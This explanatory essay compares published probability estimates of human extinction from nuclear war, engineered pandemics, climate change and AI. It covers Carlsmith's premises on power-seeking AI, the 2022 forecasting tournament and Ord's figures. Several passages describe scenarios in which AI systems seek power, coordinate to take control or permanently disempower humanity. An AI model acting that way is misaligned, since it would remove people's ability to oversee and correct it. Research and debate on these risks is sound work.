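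The second part is much less certain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate it with John F. Kennedy's judgement that the odds of war during the Cuban crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, Kennedy's lower figure would put the risk of extinction in 1962 at about 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious upper limit for the annual risk from all natural causes. However, 1962 was an exceptional year, and the 0.1% is an assumption.

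People who think nuclear war could cause extinction usually point to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. But extinction requires much more than famine. According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave the few survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

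In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024, Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war with current arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. Nuclear-winter research therefore supports predictions of mass famine much better than predictions of extinction. This is a good reason to assign a low probability, but not zero, because an undiscovered pathway may exist. Ord also expected arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot, after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads. Conclusions about today's arsenals may not hold for much larger ones.

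### Engineered pandemics

Researchers have a record of small biological attacks but no large ones. To estimate the probability of a large attack, they can assume that attacks become rarer in a regular way as the death toll rises, then extend that pattern to attacks far worse than any on record. Millett and Snyder-Beattie did this for biological warfare and terrorism using a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor.

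The estimate depends heavily on how quickly biological attacks become rarer as the death toll rises. For example, if they become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, one in 8 million of the attacks that kill at least 1,000 people would kill 8 billion. If they become only about three times rarer, the share is roughly one in 2,800. A short record of small attacks may fit both patterns. Extrapolating from small attacks also assumes that the same pattern holds up to attacks that kill everyone, though killing everyone might require quite different pathogens from killing millions.

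Researchers who break a risk into the same steps can still reach very different estimates. Two groups estimated the risk of a pandemic from experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous. Both multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection escapes control. According to Beard and colleagues, their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Such gaps arise partly because researchers must decide how far old accident records apply to modern laboratories. Ron Fouchier, the virologist with the lower estimate, pointed out that safety standards had generally improved.

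When specialists are interviewed about a scenario they have never considered, their answers may also reflect how strange the question sounds. David Manheim asked experts in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that killed a billion people, and many said it could not happen. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them think about the properties such a disease would need. After that, only one still held that view.

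### Climate change

Ord divides the climate estimate into three steps: how much carbon people emit, how much warming it causes, and how much damage the warming does. Scientists have made progress on the first two.

Many of the most alarming predictions assume the highest of four standard emissions pathways, known as RCP 8.5. Ord thinks that actual emissions are heading for somewhere between the two lowest. The key quantity for warming is climate sensitivity, which is roughly the eventual rise in temperature if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. The doubling alone would cause about 1.2 °C of warming, but feedbacks from water vapour and clouds increase this. For about 40 years, scientists put the likely range, meaning a two-thirds chance, at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, which left about a one-in-six chance of a higher value. The latest assessment by the Intergovernmental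 Panel on Climate Change narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C and gave a 95% chance that sensitivity is below 5 °C.

Both changes lower the estimated existential risk, because most of it comes from extreme warming. Ord points out that people reduced the risk itself by emitting less than they otherwise would have, while the research on sensitivity showed that the risk had always been smaller than scientists feared.

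Older figures for extreme warming may therefore be out of date. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues quote a rough suggestion from 2009 of a 1% chance of 20 °C of warming, which would make the planet largely uninhabitable. Each doubling of carbon dioxide causes roughly the same amount of warming, so even at 5 °C per doubling, reaching 20 °C would take four doublings, or 16 times the pre-industrial concentration. A 1% chance of 20 °C is now hard to defend, unless feedbacks become much stronger as the planet heats up.

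The damage step remains the weakest. Beard and colleagues note that most climate models were not built to study catastrophes, so disastrous results appear as outliers, and modellers disagree about whether to take them seriously or dismiss them as model failures. A climate model also can't show whether a society under severe stress would adapt or collapse. An estimate of extinction risk from climate change therefore depends on a judgement about how people would respond, as well as on well-tested physics.

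### Carlsmith's calculation for AI

Almost every step in estimating the risk from superintelligence is a judgement. The clearest example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith wrote it while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

Carlsmith's estimate concerns what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. A system could meet this description without being a superintelligence, and the argument does not require a runaway, so his total also covers threats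 other than runaway superintelligence.

He divides the argument into six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
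| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least confident about the third and fifth premises, so his reasons for them are especially important. On the third, he expects full control of an AI system's objectives to be very difficult, because developers using current methods select systems for their measured behaviour and do not directly control or understand what the systems aim at. But he thinks tests would expose many problems, and developers would fear lawsuits, regulation and harm to themselves. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Governments might respond to such a disaster with strict laws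 or even a ban, much as several countries cut back nuclear power after high-profile accidents. They might also fail to respond, particularly if AI improved too fast for them to learn from earlier failures.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He published only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about.

The result is sensitive to the third and fifth of Carlsmith's figures. If both are 80% instead of 40% and the other four stay the same, the total rises from 5% to about 21%. If both are 10%, it falls to about 0.3%. Reasonable-sounding changes to two figures can therefore move the total by a factor of 64. Raising the first figure has less effect. If APS systems were certain to arrive by 2070 and the other figures stayed the same, the total would be about 8%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs produced totals from about 1% to about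 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

### Objections to multiplying many steps

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the method understates the risk. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to lower the total. Someone who put 50% on every premise would get 12.5% from three premises and about 1.5% from six. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95% for a shorter, three-premise version of the argument, which comes to 77%. Carlsmith's own figures for that version are 65%, 35% and 20%, or about 5% again. This agreement is only weak evidence that his method is unbiased, since he deliberately kept his figures consistent across the versions.

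People may also forget to adjust the probabilities of later premises after assuming that earlier ones are true. Suppose three premises all depend on whether AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely would give each premise 50% on its own. Multiplying these figures gives 12.5%, but the correct answer is 36.5%, because all three would usually be true or false together. Multiplication is valid if each figure takes the earlier premises into account, but few people can reliably imagine how a trillion-dollar AI disaster should change their view of what comes next.

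The choice of steps is partly arbitrary, too. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a separate precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and know whether they are still in training. Adding this condition to Carlsmith's list with a probability of 80% would cut his total to about 4%, even though nothing about the world would have changed. Avoiding this would require raising any of the other probabilities that already reflected the new condition.

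Carlsmith replies that some events do require several things to go wrong. He thinks even the shortest version of the argument has about three parts: powerful AI has to arrive, controlling it has to be difficult, and humanity has to fail to solve that problem. Soares would like people to do the same for survival, listing everything that has to go right and multiplying the probabilities. Carlsmith doubts that every item on such a list would be necessary. For example, humanity might survive with very little time to prepare if AI turned out to be easy to control.

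His six premises also leave out some ways a catastrophe could happen. Someone could release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. A system that did not count as APS could still seek power. Carlsmith therefore treats his total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, given his other assumptions, and says he would probably add one or two percentage points. His estimate entirely excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to gain power over others.

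Both objections suggest that 5% is too low, but Carlsmith also gives two reasons to suspect that it is too high. He thinks the story is "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that detailed predictions like this one are usually wrong. He also admits that most of the people he talks to most about AI risk already worry about it. He tried to allow for both points, but no calculation can show whether he allowed enough. The arithmetic is most useful for finding where people disagree. For instance, Soares and Carlsmith both think that APS systems are more likely than not by 2070, but they differ enormously on whether humanity would keep control of them.

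### Putting frequencies and judgements in one list

The frequency of asteroid impacts and Carlsmith's 5% are different kinds of probability. The frequency measures how often impacts have happened, while Carlsmith's figure is a degree of belief about an event that will happen at most once. A government dividing money between asteroid detection and AI safety still needs a degree of belief about both risks, and a good frequency is strong evidence for the asteroid risk. The two figures can appear in the same list if it also shows how well each is supported.

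Beard and colleagues rated each method for how well it uses the available evidence (rigour) and how well it handles uncertainty.

| Method | Examples of its use | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending past records and simple models | Asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war | Low | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | Climate, asteroids, pandemics | High | High |
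| Fault trees | Nuclear war, AI | Medium | Low |
| One person's judgement | Climate, asteroids, nuclear war | Low to medium | Very low |
| Averaging a survey of experts | AI, nuclear war | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Pandemics, nuclear war | Medium to high | Medium |

By these ratings, an estimate that starts from historical data is not necessarily better than a judgement. Asteroid estimates are reliable because the record is long, the process is stable and astronomers can check the estimates by looking for asteroids. Records of laboratory accidents have none of these advantages.

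Expert judgement about AI is hard to check. In other fields, researchers can give more weight to experts who have predicted similar events correctly, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, are much less accurate on events more than a year away. Beard and colleagues recommend more structured methods for AI, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This can expose bad reasoning, but it can't make up for missing evidence.

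Every entry in the list must also cover the same period and outcome, because the probability depends on how severe a catastrophe must be to count, as Baum argues in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020).

When those conditions are met, some comparisons are fairly secure. An annual natural risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about 0.06% between 2021 and 2070, and even 1 in 14,000 comes to only 0.35%. Both are below Carlsmith's lowest total of 1%, so anyone who accepts his range should rank power-seeking AI above all natural hazards combined. Someone who puts the AI risk at 0.01% would disagree, and the survival record can't be used to show which of them is right.

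The ranking of AI above nuclear war is less certain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it does. The risk by 2070 would then be about 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's original total. If the chance that a war causes extinction were 10%, the two threats would be about equal. Ord found no pathway from nuclear war to extinction, which is a strong reason to reject 10%, but choosing between 1% and 0.01% relies on judgement nearly as much as Carlsmith's estimate did.

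## What the published comparisons found

Three published comparisons put AI and most of the other threats on a single scale: a survey at an Oxford conference in 2008, a table that Ord published in 2020, and a forecasting tournament in 2022. In all three, AI ranks first or joint first when the outcome is extinction or existential catastrophe. The AI estimates range from 0.38% to 10%. The relative order of nuclear war and engineered pandemics varies between the comparisons.

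### Who answered, and what they estimated

At a conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) and advised readers to treat them with caution. The survey was informal, and they do not say how many people answered. They also left out blank answers, so the medians are too high if some people skipped questions about events they thought had no chance of happening. The questions did not cover climate change or asteroids, though some respondents named these as significant risks.

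Ord's figures are one person's judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total for all risks was 1 in 6. These figures should be higher than estimates of extinction alone, since existential catastrophe is the broader term.

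The largest comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their figures. "Catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that the population fell below 5,000. The figures for "domain experts" come only from specialists in each threat, about 30 people for AI and 13 for nuclear war.

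Forecasters can't be rewarded after an extinction they correctly predicted, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. This method rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that the method is new and that nobody knows whether it identifies people who are accurate about the distant future.

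Michael Aird (2020) collected many other estimates in a database. It includes Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, which estimated the chance within 100 years that civilisation would collapse and never recover, or that everyone would die. It also includes James Fodor's reply to *The Precipice*, which gave much lower figures for AI and engineered pandemics. Aird warns that the estimates are unlikely to be independent, because many of the people who made them had seen one another's figures.

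Figures in the table are roughly comparable if they share an outcome in the first column. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Outcome and period | Source | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | Climate change | Natural hazards | All threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 2008 conference | 5% | 2% | 1% | – | – | 19% |
| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | – | 0.0043% | 1% |
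| Extinction by 2100 | Domain experts, 2022 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | – | – | 6% |
| A billion deaths by 2100 | 2008 conference | 5% | 10% | 10% | – | – | – |
| Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 4% | – | 0.05% | 9% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Domain experts, 2022 | 12% | – | 8% | – | – | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe in 100 years | Ord, 2020 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 17% |
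| Existential catastrophe in 100 years | Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0–10% | – | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.00016% | – |
| Existential catastrophe in 100 years | Fodor, 2020 | 0.05% | 0.0002% (extinction only) | – | – | – | – |

A billion people were about 15% of humanity in 2008, so the conference's figures for a billion deaths are roughly comparable to the tournament's catastrophe figures. The figures in the AI column differ in scope, because the conference survey covered "superintelligent AI" and the tournament covered AI of any kind.

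### AI's rank rises with the severity of the outcome

The 2008 survey covered eight kinds of disaster at three levels of severity. For a disaster that killed at least a million people, superintelligent AI ranked seventh at 10%, compared with 60% for natural pandemics, 30% for nuclear war and 15% for nuclear terrorism. For a billion deaths, AI ranked behind nuclear war and engineered pandemics. For extinction, it tied for first at 5% with molecular nanotechnology weapons, which are built by machines that assemble matter molecule by molecule.

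The median estimate for AI was 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction, so the respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. For nuclear war, the median was 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction.

The tournament produced a similar pattern 14 years later. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts suggests that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones. For the domain experts, the shares are 25% and 7%. These percentages are rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't give the median of the forecasters' individual ratios.

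In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that participants gave AI the highest extinction risk because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. According to Hadshar, some forecasters doubted that it would, arguing that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others made a similar point about nuclear war, which would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and probably spare isolated Pacific islands.

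Ord's estimate also covers an AI that permanently takes control but lets people live. The tournament's extinction figures leave this outcome out, and its catastrophe figures would include it only if more than a tenth of humanity died. The tournament therefore probably understates AI's share of existential risk, by an amount that can't be calculated from the published figures.

### The end date changes the order too

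The superforecasters also gave figures for earlier dates. For extinction by 2030, they put nuclear war first at 0.001%, natural causes second at 0.0004%, and AI last at 0.0001%. For extinction by 2050, they put AI first at 0.03%, followed by nuclear war at 0.01% and natural causes at 0.0014%. The domain experts put both AI and nuclear war at 0.02% by 2030, but they put AI at 1.1% and nuclear war at 0.12% by 2050.

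The smallest of these figures should not carry much weight. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. A comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* asks whether the experts' AI figures might partly reflect the same effect. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters should both be less affected, because experts mostly had considered views already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This seems likely, but even an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still be large.

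Errors of this kind distort the absolute figures more than the ranking. If asking in percentages inflates every estimate by a similar factor, the ranking does not change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for biological threats and nuclear war, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how dangerous the world is in general.

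### Engineered pandemics or nuclear war in second place

The estimates agree much less on how to rank the risks below AI. Ord judged an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics to be about 33 times as likely as one from nuclear war. The superforecasters judged extinction from nuclear war to be about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. The respondents in 2008 ranked pandemics above nuclear war, but only by a factor of two.

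Hadshar says that the superforecasters and Ord agree on the ratios between the risks, with AI about ten times as dangerous as nuclear war and nuclear war about ten times as dangerous as natural hazards. They agree reasonably well on the second ratio but poorly on the first, since AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war in Ord's 2020 table and only five times as dangerous in the superforecasters' figures.

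The tournament's figures for pathogens also deserve less confidence than its other figures. The institute's funders worried that an open discussion might give ideas to somebody who wanted to cause a pandemic, so the organisers left the pathogen questions out of the team discussions and asked them in a separate survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both groups considered biological threats less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause catastrophe or extinction. But the domain experts' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen was 1%, higher than their 0.55% for nuclear war. Only seven biorisk experts completed the survey after the tournament, so the experts' order for these two threats could easily have been the reverse.

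Estimates for engineered pandemics vary more than those for any other major threat. Ord's 3.3% is more than 16,000 times Fodor's 0.0002%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from past attacks and got a figure in between, which Aird lists as 0.00019% a year, or about 0.02% over a century. Ord put nuclear war at 0.1%, so engineered pandemics would rank below it at 0.02% and far above it at 3.3%.

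Estimates of the risk from nuclear war also vary widely. Forecasts listed by the Forecasting Research Institute range from 0.005% to 1.58% over roughly a century, although they cover slightly different outcomes. The superforecasters and the nuclear experts differed by only a factor of two on catastrophe but by a factor of seven on extinction. The institute suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a war. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would cause one. Some also suspected that researchers who had campaigned for arms control exaggerated the effects, though they admitted that alarming results might have led the researchers to campaign.

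### What the 1 in 10 for AI includes

Readers often quote Ord's 1 in 10 as an estimate for superintelligence. It may cover more than that. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird points out that *The Precipice* does not precisely define "unaligned AI". It could mean any of these:

- An AI that pursues goals of its own and seizes power.
- An AI that tries to do what its operators want but makes a catastrophic mistake.
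- An AI that faithfully serves a malicious operator.
- An AI that follows the values people think they have, when those values are mistaken.
- A system with no goals of its own that causes harm indirectly, for example by making nuclear deterrence less stable.

The book concentrates on an AI seizing control, but it also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual slide into a future run by AI systems. If the 1 in 10 figure covers all three, the risk of an AI seizing control must be smaller. If it covers only the first, the total risk from AI is larger.

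Ord wrote that each figure in the table could easily be three times too high or too low. That would put AI between about 3% and 30% and engineered pandemics between about 1% and 10%. These ranges overlap, so their order is uncertain. Nuclear war would be between about 0.03% and 0.3%, well below AI's entire range.

Aird found a factor of three surprisingly confident for a subject where even the order of magnitude is uncertain. One reader suggested to him that if an author rounds to the nearest power of ten, any error larger than a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10) would have led to a different rounded figure. The factor of three may therefore reflect the rounding more than the amount of evidence.

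People who quote the 2020 table usually leave out two of its rows. It gives unforeseen risks from human activity a probability of 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics, and other human-made risks, including nanotechnology and dystopian scenarios, 1 in 50. Each is at least 20 times the figure for nuclear war or climate change. By these estimates, dangers that nobody has identified yet tie for second place, but a ranking of named threats can't include them.

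### Why the tournament did not produce agreement

The organisers paid participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was true even of the most active participants. The two groups were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI and closest on nuclear war. Alexander reports that the institute asked a few forecasters again in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and that they mostly kept their views.

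The survey after the tournament suggests that only a small part of the disagreement came from superforecasters expecting powerful AI to arrive much later. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI had arrived by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. This narrowed the gap between the groups from a factor of about nine to a factor of six. The questions were not quite identical, since the later one did not say that AI had to be the cause of the extinction.

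The most and least worried participants also agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-term indicators. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement concluded that the real dispute was between the inside view and the outside view. Someone taking the inside view reasons from the details of how AI works and what might go wrong. Someone taking the outside view looks at how similar predictions have turned out, and notes that people have often exaggerated the effects of new technologies and that predictions of the end of the world have always failed.

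Astral Codex Ten quotes a similar account from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He guessed that about half the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century. Many of his colleagues remembered decades of hype and assumed recent progress was more of the same. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he had not noticed anybody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If his experience was typical, participants failed to agree partly because of the format. Another participant said he had never had a conversation in written comment threads that changed both people's minds, and would have preferred calls.

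The makeup of the groups may also explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement have discussed extinction from AI for years, which might make them better informed about it or more inclined to believe in it. About half of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out before the end, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction risk.

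Some evidence favors trusting the lower figures. People who were good at predicting the other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of every risk. Among the top fifth by this measure, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the experts' figure comes from only five people. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters did better mainly because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small community who have often discussed forecasts together, so knowing what their friends would say may not make them more accurate about AI.

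Forecasts that have already come due provide a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts performed equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Some readers had considered the experts' estimates less reliable because the experts had no forecasting record, and this result removes that reason for dismissing them. It doesn't show which group is right about 2100, since a person could be good at predicting the next three years and have no idea what a superintelligence would do.

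All of the tournament's forecasts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after participants stopped updating them. Some were soon out of date. According to Astral Codex Ten, the superforecasters' median for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a leak in 2023 suggested that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI rose from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Alexander calculated that the same proportional increase would have raised the superforecasters' estimate from about 2% to 5%. AI would then have ranked above nuclear war, which they put at 4%, for catastrophe as well. The calculation assumes that the superforecasters would have reacted like Metaculus users, but most of those who spoke to the institute in 2023 had not.

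Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. After studying the tournament, he lowered this to between 20% and 25%, still several times higher than the experts' median. He found it hard to defer to a group whose arguments he considered weak. This is understandable, but a survey can't change many minds if everybody discounts the arguments they find weak.

### Fodor's case that the estimates are too high

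Fodor's objection to *The Precipice* is that its AI and pandemic figures come without a calculation that anyone could check. He breaks each catastrophe into conditions and estimates them separately. For AI, he asks for four:

1. Somebody develops an AI within a century that outperforms humans at essentially everything (50%).
2. It becomes able to take power from humanity (10%).
3. It has a reason to do so (10%).
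4. It kills everyone or keeps control permanently (10%).

Multiplying these gives 0.05%, which is 200 times lower than 1 in 10. Hadshar lists his estimate as 0.0005%, apparently through an error in converting it to a percentage, but Aird gives the correct figure.

On the second condition, Fodor argues that intelligence is not the same as power. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who were not the greatest minds of their time, took over existing organisations by inspiring loyalty and fear. He thinks this would be hard for an AI without a body. On the third, he objects that the argument assumes an AI that tries to maximise a reward, whereas people often settle for an outcome that is good enough. On the fourth, he points out that a superintelligence might change its goals, so its rule might not last.

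The AI researcher Rohin Shah disputed some of the inputs. He saw no reason why an AI could not deal with people through a screen, as most office workers did during the pandemic. He argued that if power depends on an ability other than intelligence, one should ask whether AI could become superhuman at that ability. He also thought it very unlikely that an AI hostile enough to subjugate humanity would later relent. His own figures for the four conditions (80%, 5%, 30% and 99%) give a risk of about 1.2%.

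Shah then changed the second and third conditions. Fodor's version seems to require one AI to overpower everybody, but Shah expected many AI systems, which might take power by coordinating. He gave that a 10% chance if sufficiently capable AI existed, which brings the total to about 8%. The change matters more than any individual figure. People can reach a low estimate by describing one route to disaster too narrowly, or a high one by accepting a vivid story too easily.

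Fodor's argument about pandemics is stronger. A pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to leave only about 7,000 survivors. The deadliest known disease that spreads readily between humans, the Zaire strain of Ebola, kills about 90% of those it infects. The pathogen would also have to spread before people noticed it, survive in every climate and leave no group immune. Its makers could hardly confirm any of this without testing it on large numbers of people. A government would have little use for it as a deterrent, because proving it had the weapon might reveal enough for others to develop a defence.

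He puts the chance that such a pathogen is possible at 1%. He then multiplies this by the chances that it becomes feasible within a century (10%), that somebody makes and releases it (20%), that public health fails in every major country (10%) and that medicine fails (10%), which gives 0.0002%. The last two conditions are probably related, since a pathogen that defeated quarantine by spreading unnoticed would also leave less time to develop a vaccine. If medicine always failed when public health did, the total would be ten times higher, but still only 0.002%.

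Fodor does not want readers to take his numbers very seriously. He translated "unlikely" into 10% and "very unlikely" into 1%, so most of the precision comes from that choice. His figures make AI 250 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, a far bigger lead than it has in *The Precipice*. But his 0.05% for AI is only half of Ord's figure for either nuclear war or climate change. Anyone who accepted his estimate for AI but kept the other figures in the 2020 table would no longer rank AI first.

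Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI, 0% to 10%, is also too wide to rank it against other threats. At the upper end, AI is 1,000 times as dangerous as climate change, which they put at 0.01%, and at the lower end it is the least dangerous threat on their list.

### How the order had changed by 2024

In his talk in February 2024, Ord reviewed his four main estimates but did not change the numbers, because he had rounded them heavily and thought none had moved very far. He said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He had put both nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000, so nuclear war now ranks as the greater danger of the two.

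He considered the nuclear risk higher partly because he expected arsenals to grow again after decades of decline. He also thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war than anyone had anticipated when he wrote the book. Meanwhile, the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field.

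Covid-19 had exposed weaknesses in the institutions that were supposed to manage pandemics, and governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next one. But companies produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two. Two other technologies encouraged him. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect an unknown pathogen, and better air filtration or germicidal light could slow transmission indoors. Both would help against engineered diseases as well as natural ones. However, language models might help more people learn to make a dangerous pathogen.

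The most important change in AI was the shift from game-playing agents to language models. When he wrote the book, the leading systems learned by trial and error to defeat an opponent. By 2024 they learned from human writing and were not inherently agents. The central scenario of his AI chapter, in which an agent pursues its own goal against human resistance, therefore no longer applied directly. Language models had also absorbed a great deal about human values, so the difficulty had shifted from teaching AI what people value to making it care about those values. He thought their abilities might level off near the human level, because they learn from text written by humans.

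These reassuring points have weakened since the talk. Companies have turned language models into agents, as he expected, and they now train them by trial and error as well as on human writing. He also worried that competition between Microsoft and Google had turned a race between a few laboratories into one between some of the largest companies in the world. He feared this would make it harder for a laboratory to stop if its systems became too dangerous. He weighed this against the rapid growth of government interest, including the first international summit on AI safety and new safety institutes in Britain and the United States.

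### Statements and budgets

Some well-known lists do not rank threats by probability. In a one-sentence statement from May 2023, quoted in The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, the Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the deep learning methods behind modern AI. They agreed that AI belongs in the same category as the other two threats, but they could still disagree about which of the three is the most dangerous, or whether AI would become dangerous in 2030 or 2080.

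The tournament also asked participants how they would divide resources between threats. The organisers put three versions of the question, both before and after the tournament:

- How would you divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk?
- How would you assign 100 new researchers?
- If nobody were spending anything on catastrophic risks, how would you divide $50 billion?

Both groups gave AI the largest share in almost every case. The superforecasters gave it the most extra money and researchers even though they considered nuclear war more likely to cause a catastrophe and put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The only exception was their answer to the $50 billion question after the tournament, when they gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded compared with other threats. The exception fits this explanation,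 because that question assumed nobody was spending anything on any threat, which made AI no more neglected than nuclear war.

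## Testing whether superintelligence belongs to the second half of the century

Most estimates in the published comparisons cover a whole century, so they don't show how much of the danger falls before 2050. The 2022 tournament is an exception. Its superforecasters placed more than 90% of this century's risk of extinction from AI after 2050, and its domain experts placed about 63% there. Both groups' forecasts supported the late-century claim, but they were made before ChatGPT came out, and many forecasters have changed their minds since.

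Testing the claim against newer evidence requires two forecasts: when AGI will arrive, and how long superintelligence will take to follow.

### What experts expected when the academic made the claim

The anonymous academic who called runaway superintelligence a late-century problem in 2016 could have cited a survey that Bostrom helped run. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

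The median respondent gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median date for even odds was also 2040 among people from the AGI conferences, the largest group, and 2048 or 2050 in the other three groups. Asked how soon after that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30 years. The most-cited authors were more cautious, with medians of 5% and 50%. If high-level machine intelligence arrived in 2050, as their median implied, they would have given superintelligence only even odds by 2080, so the late-century claim was a fair reading of their views.

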